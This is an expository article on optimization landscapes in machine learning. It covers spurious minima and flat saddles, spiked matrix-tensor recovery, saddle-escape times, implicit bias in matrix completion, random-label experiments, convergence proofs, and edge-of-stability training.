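The result depends on what information the algorithm uses. Each labeled example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the subset from little more than n examples. Stochastic gradient descent also uses individual examples, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that it can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the starting network is carefully designed, without depending on the subset. Furman and colleagues cite a later result that parities remain hard for stochastic gradient descent at moderate batch sizes. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) mainly shows that a transformer can learn parity efficiently when it is trained to work through the intermediate steps, and it also extends the variance bound to finite data sets.

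### No spurious minima among minimum-norm points

Furman and colleagues study the population loss with squared error and assume that the target is realizable, meaning that some setting of the parameters fits it exactly. A point has minimum norm if no other setting gives the same outputs with a smaller sum of squared parameters. They prove three theorems that hold for every realizable target, including the parities.

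1. Every local minimum that has minimum norm is a global minimum, with zero loss.
2. From every point with nonzero loss, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss rising along the way.
3. Every critical point that is not a global minimum is rank-deficient. This means that at some node, the slices of the array along one of the tree's internal edges are linearly dependent.

They checked the first and third theorems with the proof assistant Lean, but not the second, which relies on results from algebraic geometry.

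The first theorem fails without the minimum-norm condition. In the counterexample, the target is a 3 × 3 × 3 array with three ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A central array and three leaf matrices fit two of the ones and miss the third. The central array also has six nonzero entries that don't affect the output, because the leaf matrices multiply them by zero. Fitting the third one requires changing all three leaf matrices, and changes of size s raise that entry only by order s³. The same changes make the six entries affect the output, which creates errors of size s and raises the loss by order s². For small s this outweighs the improvement, so the point is a spurious local minimum. It does not have minimum norm, because setting the six entries to zero would reduce the squared norm from 14 to 8 without changing the output.

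For these networks, minimum norm is equivalent to a balance condition between neighboring nodes that generalizes the one for deep linear networks. Gradient flow preserves this balance, so a run that starts at a minimum-norm point can't converge to a spurious minimum. The landscape as a whole is not benign, because it has spurious minima elsewhere and some of its saddles are non-strict.

Furman and colleagues also show that weight decay makes any imbalance shrink exponentially, and they summarize their results by saying there are no spurious minima for regularized solutions. This summary is misleading, because the first theorem applies to the loss without weight decay, and weight decay changes the loss. For example, a chain of three weights is a tree tensor network, and with weight decay it has a spurious minimum at the origin.

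The other assumptions matter too. Spurious minima can appear if the target is not realizable, if the loss is not the squared error, or if the nodes form a ring instead of a tree.

### How a target can make a saddle flat

At a minimum-norm critical point with nonzero loss, some connected group of nodes has an unused direction on every edge between them. The proof shows that the loss falls when all these nodes change at once to use those directions. If one node changes and its neighbor does not, the neighbor multiplies the change by zero. With N nodes in the group and changes of size t, the output changes by order tᴺ and the loss can fall by the same order, so the loss is flatter along this path when more nodes have to change together.

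For parity, Furman and colleagues consider the network in which every entry of every array is ½. It outputs (½, ½) for every input, giving equal weight to both answers. They prove that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2, where n is a power of two and at least 4. So close to the point, moving a distance r from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), where the constant may depend on n.

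The bound follows from the structure of parity. A gate at the bottom of the tree whose entries are all ½ gives the same output whatever its two input bits are. While any such gate is unchanged, the network's output cannot depend on those two bits, and a function that ignores even one bit is uncorrelated with the parity of all of them. The root must also change, because otherwise it gives both answers equal weight. The loss can therefore fall only when all n/2 bottom gates and the root change together.

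We can see how flat the loss is by moving all the gates together from the uniform array to XOR, using the entries ½ + t(XOR − ½). The network is at the saddle when t = 0 and computes parity exactly when t = 1. The loss along this path is ⅛(1 − tⁿ⁻¹)². The table shows how much of the initial loss is gone at intermediate values of t.

| Inputs n | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 93% |
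| 8 | 1.6% | 73% |
| 16 | 0.006% | 37% |
| 32 | 0.0000001% | 7.5% |

Furman and colleagues conjecture that no path leaves the saddle at a lower order than this one. They checked this numerically for 4 and 8 inputs.

Flatness of this kind slows gradient flow. If the loss falls like s² at distance s from the saddle along some direction, the time to leave from an initial distance s₀ grows only with the logarithm of 1/s₀. If the loss falls like sᵏ with k above 2, the time grows like (1/s₀)ᵏ⁻². For k = 7 and s₀ = 0.1, this factor is 100,000.

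In deep linear networks, depth alone is enough to cause flat saddles, but here the target also matters. If the target is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), the uniform network is not a critical point. This formula is true for only 7 of the 16 inputs, so shifting the root's output toward "false" lowers the loss at first order.

The saddle does not yet explain why parities are hard to learn. Every target on this tree has an equally flat saddle at the origin, because the output is a product of all n − 1 arrays, so flat saddles alone do not distinguish hard targets from easy ones. An explanation would have to show that training comes close to such a saddle for hard targets but not for easy ones. Furman and colleagues propose the saddles only as a possible cause and note that the noise in stochastic gradient descent could change the escape time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that the failures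 in their experiments came from uninformative gradients and were unrelated to minima or saddles. Their variance bound applies at any fixed setting of the weights, whether or not a saddle is nearby.

Although the cause is unknown, the two theorems together show that a model can be hard to train even when spurious minima are not the obstacle. Long chains of single weights were already an example, but wider layers or a better starting point largely fix the problem there. Under the statistical-query assumptions, no architecture or starting point chosen without knowledge of the subset can help with parities.

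### The spiked matrix-tensor model

The opposite case comes from statistical physics. A hidden vector σ\* of length 1 points in a random direction in N dimensions. The data are a matrix and an array with p indices, called a tensor, both built from σ\* and covered with independent Gaussian noise:

Yᵢⱼ = √N σ\*ᵢσ\*ⱼ + noise of variance Δ₂,

T_(i₁…i_p) = √(N(p − 1)!) σ\*_(i₁)⋯σ\*_(i_p) + noise of variance Δ_p.

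The task is to find the unit vector σ that best fits both the matrix and the tensor in squared error. With the matrix alone, this is rank-1 matrix recovery with noise and has a simple landscape. Adding the tensor makes the landscape rough. The quantity 1/Δ₂ measures the matrix's signal strength relative to its noise. A local minimum counts as spurious here if it is much less correlated with σ\* than the best minima.

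Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Passed & Spurious*, calculated the expected number of minima with the Kac-Rice formula, a standard tool for counting the critical points of random functions. They also solved equations that describe gradient flow in the limit of large N. They found that gradient flow can succeed while spurious minima are still present. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, then explained why and derived a formula for the threshold. Gradient flow finds the signal when

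Δ₂ < (−Δ_p + √(Δ_p² + 4(p − 1)Δ_p)) / (2(p − 1)).

For p = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, the right side is ½, so the signal strength 1/Δ₂ must exceed 2. The numerical estimate in the earlier paper was 1.97.

| Signal strength 1/Δ₂ | Spurious minima | Gradient flow from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | exponentially many | stays uncorrelated with σ\* |
| 2 to 2.57 | exponentially many | finds the signal |
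| above 2.57 | none | finds the signal |

The failure below a signal strength of 2 applies to running times that do not grow with N, and does not mean that the data contain too little information. Approximate message passing, an iterative method whose fixed points are critical points of the same loss, finds the signal at any strength above 1.62. Between 1.62 and 2, success therefore depends on the algorithm, even though the landscape is the same.

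Gradient flow doesn't suddenly change speed where the spurious minima disappear, either. When Δ₃ = 4, these minima are absent above a signal strength of 1.57. As the signal weakens, gradient flow slows considerably before the strength falls to 1.57, but the time it needs becomes infinite only at about 1.35.

### How gradient flow gets past the minima

The explanation comes from the Hessian at critical points that are uncorrelated with the signal. Up to a positive factor, it equals

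W + tI − θeeᵀ,

where W is a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2, I is the identity and e is a unit vector pointing toward the signal. The number t is typically larger at critical points with lower loss.

Without the last term, the eigenvalues run from t − 2 to t + 2, so a critical point is a minimum if t is above 2. The minima with the highest loss have t close to 2, which makes them almost flat in some directions. They are also the most numerous, and gradient flow from a random start heads toward them.

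The last term represents the pull of the signal. For p = 3 its strength is

θ = (1/Δ₂) / √(2/Δ₃ + 1/Δ₂).

While θ is at most 1, this term leaves the lowest eigenvalue essentially unchanged. Once θ exceeds 1, a single eigenvalue, t − θ − 1/θ, separates from the rest, and its eigenvector is correlated with the signal. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. At t = 2 the separated eigenvalue is −(θ − 1)²/θ, which is negative, so the minima that had trapped gradient flow are now saddles with a downward direction toward the signal. For Δ₃ = 1, θ reaches 1 when the signal strength is 2.

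Deeper minima have a larger t and remain minima at higher signal strengths. At a signal strength of 2.3, θ is about 1.11, and critical points with t above about 2.01 are still minima. The probability that a random start leads to one of them goes to zero as N grows, so they do not hinder training. In a low-dimensional problem, bad minima would attract a fixed share of the starting points.

The numerical solutions match this account. At signal strengths of 1.5 and 1.9, the loss levels off at the predicted height of the almost flat minima and stays there. At 2.3 and 2.7, it also levels off near this height but later drops to the global minimum. Direct simulations with N = 65,535 agree closely with the equations.

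### How secure the threshold is

Mathematically, the threshold formula is a conjecture. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived it both from the Hessian and from the equations for gradient flow, and the two derivations agree with each other and with the numerical estimates. Both rely on assumptions from spin-glass theory about where gradient flow ends up when there is no signal.

*On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023) casts doubt on part of this theory. It studies random functions that mix two orders of interaction, as the noise in the matrix-tensor model does. According to the older theory, gradient descent loses its dependence on the starting point and approaches the loss at which typical critical points change from saddles to minima. Folena and Zamponi found that it stops at a higher loss and seems to keep some dependence on where it started.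 The difference is too small to detect when the two orders are close, as they are for p = 3, but it grows quickly as they move apart. According to *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), how the final loss depends on the starting point is an open problem.

The threshold may hold despite this correction, because Folena and Zamponi still found that descent ends at minima with almost flat directions. The Hessian calculation depends mainly on this property, whatever the loss at those minima.

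The mechanism also seems to operate in phase retrieval, which recovers a vector from the sizes of its projections and amounts to training a very simple neural network. In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), gradient flow failed with 6 samples per dimension and quickly succeeded with 18 or 24. In one run with 10, the training loss leveled off near the height of the trapping minima, then fell after an eigenvalue separated from the rest of the Hessian's spectrum. *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024) calculates when this separation happens during the descent. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) extends the condition for separation to points already partly correlated with the signal.

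### What carries over to real networks

These models show that training can be inefficient even when no spurious minima lie in its path, and that it can succeed when the landscape does have spurious minima. But they are only counterexamples to general claims, so they don't establish what happens in any particular real network.

Unlike in real networks, each input enters a tree tensor network only once. The landscape theorems also assume a realizable target and the population loss. Networks with a bilinear activation become tree tensor networks if one adds an operation that copies inputs, but the theorems do not cover that operation. ReLU networks fail on parities too, but they have spurious minima, so we cannot tell which obstacle causes the failure. The hardness theorem is a worst-case result and does not imply that flat saddles or weak gradients slow training on ordinary images or text.

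The matrix-tensor model has a single hidden direction, Gaussian noise and a dimension that goes to infinity, so its thresholds do not transfer to real networks. The fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier gives more direct evidence for the broader point that training can succeed despite spurious minima. But the larger teacher-student networks of equal width show that high dimension does not always make such minima harmless.

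## What a landscape theorem leaves out: speed, starting point and choice of minimum

On a benign landscape, gradient descent from a random start can converge only to a global minimum. But this property gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes, and it does not determine which global minimum gradient descent reaches when there are many. In neural networks, either the training time or the choice of minimum can determine whether the trained model is useful.

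### A chain of strict saddles

Du and colleagues built their 2017 example by placing strict saddles one after another. Near each saddle, the loss curves downward along one coordinate and upward along the coordinates that gradient descent will need to leave later saddles. So while gradient descent leaves the first saddle, it pushes the second coordinate toward zero, which makes the second saddle harder to leave.

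Suppose the upward curvature is three times the downward curvature, every coordinate starts at 1/2, and a saddle's neighborhood ends where its escaping coordinate reaches 1. With very small steps, each later coordinate shrinks by a factor of 8 every time the escaping coordinate doubles. The first coordinate has to double once. By then the second has fallen to 1/16, so it has to double four times. The third needs 16 doublings, the fourth needs 64, and the tenth needs 4⁹ = 262,144.

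The full construction joins such pieces and their mirror images into a smooth function of d variables with 2ᵈ equally good minima. The function's derivatives grow at most polynomially with d. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random point in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. The same holds with high probability for Gaussian starting points.

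Adding noise removes the problem, because a random jump near a saddle restores the coordinates that have shrunk. If the jump leaves the next coordinate at about 0.01, escaping each saddle takes about seven doublings, however many saddles came before it. Perturbed gradient descent therefore needs only polynomially many steps. In simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, the time per saddle grew by a constant factor from one saddle to the next for plain gradient descent and stayed roughly the same for the perturbed version.

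The example is a worst case. Its minima lie outside the region where the runs start, and Du and colleagues left open whether the slowdown persists when the minima lie inside it. They also point to a matrix square-root problem in which gradient descent provably stays away from all the saddles. But the slowdown does not require many dimensions. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, found exponential escape times for functions of two variables. Training can be slow for other reasons, as in deep linear networks with one unit per layer.

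### Many global minima

A landscape theorem can leave the answer to a completion problem undetermined, even for a 2 × 2 matrix. Suppose three entries equal 1 and the bottom right entry, x, is missing. With search rank 2, LRᵀ can be any 2 × 2 matrix, so every value of x gives zero loss. By Laurent and von Brecht's theorem, every local minimum is global. The completed matrix has determinant x − 1, so it has rank 1 only if x = 1, but the landscape gives no reason to expect 1 rather than 100.

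A small starting point favors the solution with x = 1. While L and R are close to zero, their product is negligible, so each factor changes at a rate given by the other factor multiplied by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), which contains the observed entries and a zero for the missing one. The singular values of this matrix are about 1.62 and 0.62. The part of the factors along the leading singular direction therefore grows like e^(1.62t), while the rest grows no faster than e^(0.62t). If both parts start at 0.001, the second has grown at most 14-fold, to 0.014, by the time the first has grown a thousandfold. The product then has nearly rank 1, and the only rank-1 matrix that fits the data has x = 1.

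The table shows where gradient descent with very small steps ends if both factors start at s times the identity matrix. The loss is zero in every row.

| Starting scale s | Final value of the missing entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.000002 |

*Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proved a general result of this kind for matrix sensing with exact measurements. The search rank r can be any number above the true rank r\*, even one so large that infinitely many zero-loss solutions lie far from the ground truth. Gradient descent starts from a Gaussian matrix multiplied by a small number s. After a number of steps that grows only with log(1/s), the relative error in UUᵀ is at most of order s^(21/16), so making s ten times smaller lowers the bound about 20-fold.

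The proof divides gradient descent into three phases. In the first, it behaves like the power method, an iterative way of computing leading eigenvectors, and roughly aligns the columns of U with the right subspace. It then moves away from saddles where the rank of U is too low, and finally converges quickly toward the ground truth. A higher search rank shortens the first phase because a random start with more columns is better aligned.

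The conditions are strict. The measurements need RIP only at rank 2r\* + 1, but δ must be below a constant times 1/(κ⁴√r\*), where κ is the condition number of the true factor. For κ = 2, the theorem also requires s to be below about 10⁻²¹ times the size of the true factor, even when r = n. Such a small s adds relatively little time, because the number of steps grows only logarithmically as s shrinks, but it is far smaller than the 2 × 2 example needs. Starting near zero can also help when measurements contain errors, as in the overparameterized problems where the ground truth is not a global minimum.

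### Networks that fit the data and predict badly

Neural networks can also fit their training data in ways that are useless for prediction. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A small Inception network trained without weight decay or data augmentation reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, with the random ones. Fitting the random labels took only slightly longer. On the larger ImageNet dataset, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

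Networks can also be trained to fit random labels, so whatever makes the training loss easy to minimize cannot explain why they predict well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses this result to reject the idea that these networks generalize because they effectively choose from a simple class of models. The result is compatible with parities being hard to learn, because memorizing a finite set of labels is a different task from predicting new ones.

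Random and true labels give different loss functions, so this experiment does not compare minima of the same loss. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made that comparison in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They took several copies of each training image, erased some pixels, assigned random labels and trained a network to fit them. They then continued training from those weights on the original images with the true labels. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers. Training accuracy was at or just below 100% in every case.

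| Training on the true labels | Random start | Start from random-label training |
|---|---|---|
| plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| with data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| with weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| with augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

In the first row, two runs of the same algorithm on the same loss both fit the training set, but their test accuracies differ by 29 percentage points. Perfect training accuracy does not prove that the loss is exactly minimal, so the runs may have reached only approximate global minima. From the bad start, plain SGD moved only about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 from a random start, so it apparently stopped at a solution close to where it began.

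Liu and colleagues emphasize regularization, and suggest that weight decay and augmentation help by changing the landscape far from the minima. The momentum result suggests that the algorithm also matters, because momentum raises test accuracy from the bad start by 33 points without changing the loss function. Training on random labels is not always harmful, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that it can also help later training on new images.

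### Proofs that follow the descent

Because the starting point matters so much, many researchers now analyze the path of gradient descent from a particular kind of start. This approach can succeed even when the landscape has bad local minima. For every linearly separable data set, *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs a local minimum with a loss above 1/2 in a ReLU network with fixed output weights. In one of its examples, SGD probably ends at a bad local minimum if the network is small, but probably reaches a global minimum if it is large enough.

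Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved convergence for ReLU networks with one very wide hidden layer. The network has m hidden neurons, and its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x),

where each aᵣ is randomly set to 1 or −1 and stays fixed. The data are n inputs of length 1, and the weights wᵣ start as independent Gaussian vectors. The proof tracks the network's n prediction errors instead of its weights. If e is the vector of errors, then under gradient flow

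de/dt = −He,

where Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of inputs i and j multiplied by the fraction of neurons that are active on both.

For very large m, H starts close to a fixed matrix whose smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, this matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 and λ₀ = 1/3. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

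A large width keeps H from changing much. The factor 1/√m makes the gradient for each neuron small, so each wᵣ moves a total distance of order 1/√m before the errors vanish. Few neurons then switch on or off for any input, H stays near its starting value, and the errors keep shrinking. The proof requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴p³), where p is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, and the other factors increase the requirement further. Du and colleagues expected better tools to lower it.

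In the limit of infinite width, H is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. The main objection to this explanation is that the features computed by the hidden neurons barely change, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features, whereas practical networks are thought to learn useful features. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi point out that this kind of analysis also needs a large starting point, from which gradient descent on the matrix problem does not recover the low-rank ground truth. The wide-network proof therefore explains why training reaches zero loss, but not why it finds a good solution.

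A second approach needs only conditions on the loss near the starting point. In *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, Chatterjee (2026) considers a smooth, nonnegative loss f and a ball of radius R around the starting point x₀. He assumes that ‖∇f‖² ≥ cf throughout the ball and that 4f(x₀) < cR². Along the gradient flow, √f then falls by at least √c/2 per unit of distance. The flow therefore reaches zero loss within a distance of 2√(f(x₀)/c), which is less than R, so it never leaves the ball.

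For the loss (1 − vw)², the squared gradient is 4(v² + w²) times the loss. If v starts at a and w at 0, a ball of radius a/2 around the start gives c = a², and the condition holds when a > 2. The network initially outputs zero, but its large output weight makes the gradient large enough for gradient descent to reach a nearby minimum. Chatterjee uses a similar start for deep networks with smooth, increasing activations, setting the first-layer weights to zero, the weights between hidden layers to positive values, and the output weights to large values. The width need not grow with the number of examples, but the inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input coordinates. Chatterjee does not claim to cover the usual case in deep learning, where there are many more examples than that.

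A third approach looks for combinations of parameters that change simply during training. In *Behind the Scenes of Gradient Descent*, Ma, Guo and Fattahi (2022) write the learned function as a sum of basis functions. If the gradients of the coefficients stay orthogonal and do not shrink too quickly, gradient descent with small steps learns the true coefficients. This result does not require a benign landscape. In experiments with several image networks, the leading coefficients grew almost steadily. But the basis came from the trained network, so the method can so far describe a run only after it has finished.

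### A convergence theorem for general architectures

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a much broader family of networks, including transformers with smooth activations. With N examples and d outputs, one layer near the output must have more than Nd units, but the other layers can be narrow. For 50,000 examples and 10 outputs, that is more than 500,000 units, a large number but far below the n⁶ of the earlier proof. The step size must satisfy a standard smoothness bound, and the theorem excludes a few exceptional step sizes and a set of starting points with volume zero. It may also require a tiny rescaling of the layers.

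Gradient descent then reaches a region where the gradient is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Until then, each step reduces the loss by a fraction that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like H. This eigenvalue is positive at every step but can approach zero as training continues, so the theorem gives no general bound on the training time. A small gradient can also mean that the run has reached a plateau.

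Wang also proves a landscape theorem, that every critical point outside a set of volume zero is a global minimum. Wang warns that this does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum, because gradient descent can approach a critical point inside the excluded set without entering the set. For example, the spurious minima that Ding and colleagues constructed for wide sigmoid networks can form a set of volume zero, yet gradient flow from any point close enough to one of them converges to a point with the same high loss.

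### Steps at the edge of stability

The saddle-avoidance theorem of Lee and colleagues requires a step size α below 1/L, where L is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, so every Hessian eigenvalue must stay below 1/α. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that training neural networks by gradient descent on the full data set typically violates this condition. The largest eigenvalue rises to near 2/α and stays there, a regime they called the edge of stability, while the loss goes up and down over short periods but falls over longer ones.

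Where an eigenvalue equals 1/α, a step multiplies small displacements along its eigenvector by zero, so different starting points can lead to the same point. Musat and Boumal's version of the theorem does not need the bound. But the polynomial time bounds for perturbed descent depend on this kind of smoothness. So does the usual proof that each step lowers the loss, which requires eigenvalues below 2/α.

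For example, training on the loss (1 − vw)² can continue past that limit. At a minimum, the largest eigenvalue is 2(v² + w²), which is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and 4 at (1, 1). With a step size of 0.4, the limit 2/α is 5, so (1, 1) is stable and (2, 0.5) is not. Starting at (2, 0.51), gradient descent overshoots more and more, and the loss rises from 0.0004 to 1.9 within five steps. But each step also multiplies v² − w² by 1 − 4α²(1 − vw)², so modest oscillations reduce the imbalance between the weights and move the run toward flatter minima. It settles near (1, 1). With very small steps, it would have stayed near (2, 0.5), so the minimum it reaches in this example depends on the step size.

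Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same behavior in more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. These runs used random batches and AdamW, which rescales the steps for different parameters, so comparing the largest eigenvalue with 2/α is not enough to detect it. The researchers instead replaced the loss around each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation, canceled its negative curvature, and simulated training at several step sizes.

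At many checkpoints, the simulation became unstable at about the step size in use. Training moved away from this stability limit when the step size became small enough late in the run, or when the batches were small. Very large steps went far beyond the limit. In one setting, the step size averaged about ten times the estimated limit, and the final loss was worse than with smaller steps.

Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout training, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. The runs were therefore not at local minima at these checkpoints. A theorem that all local minima are global describes points these runs had not reached, and does little to explain why their loss was falling.

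Some proofs now allow large step sizes. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) reviews results for logistic-type losses in which gradient descent goes through an unstable phase before the loss begins to fall steadily.

### The case for landscape theorems

A landscape theorem's main advantage is that it does not depend on the algorithm. As Du and colleagues noted in 2017, any method that can escape strict saddles reaches a global minimum of a benign landscape from any starting point. A proof that follows one method usually has to be reworked if the method or starting point changes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, adding momentum alone changed the outcome.

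Landscape theorems also narrow down the causes of failure. If a matrix problem meets a theorem's conditions and gradient descent still gives a poor answer, spurious minima are not the cause. The cause may be slow progress or a global minimum that differs from the ground truth, and these need different remedies.

The analysis has also led to better losses and architectures. The row penalty in matrix completion and the balancing term for rectangular matrices came from attempts to prove that the landscape is benign, although gradient descent often succeeds without them. Cheng and Ge's reweighting of unevenly sampled entries and Zimmermann and colleagues' linear skip connection remove actual spurious minima. Wang gives a related argument for residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For smooth layers, adding the input almost always prevents the layer from collapsing nearby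 inputs onto a lower-dimensional set.

The two approaches overlap. Chatterjee's condition is a landscape property, a lower bound on the gradient, but it has to hold only in a ball around the starting point, so the loss can have spurious minima elsewhere. The condition also gives a rate of convergence, which a list of critical points cannot provide.
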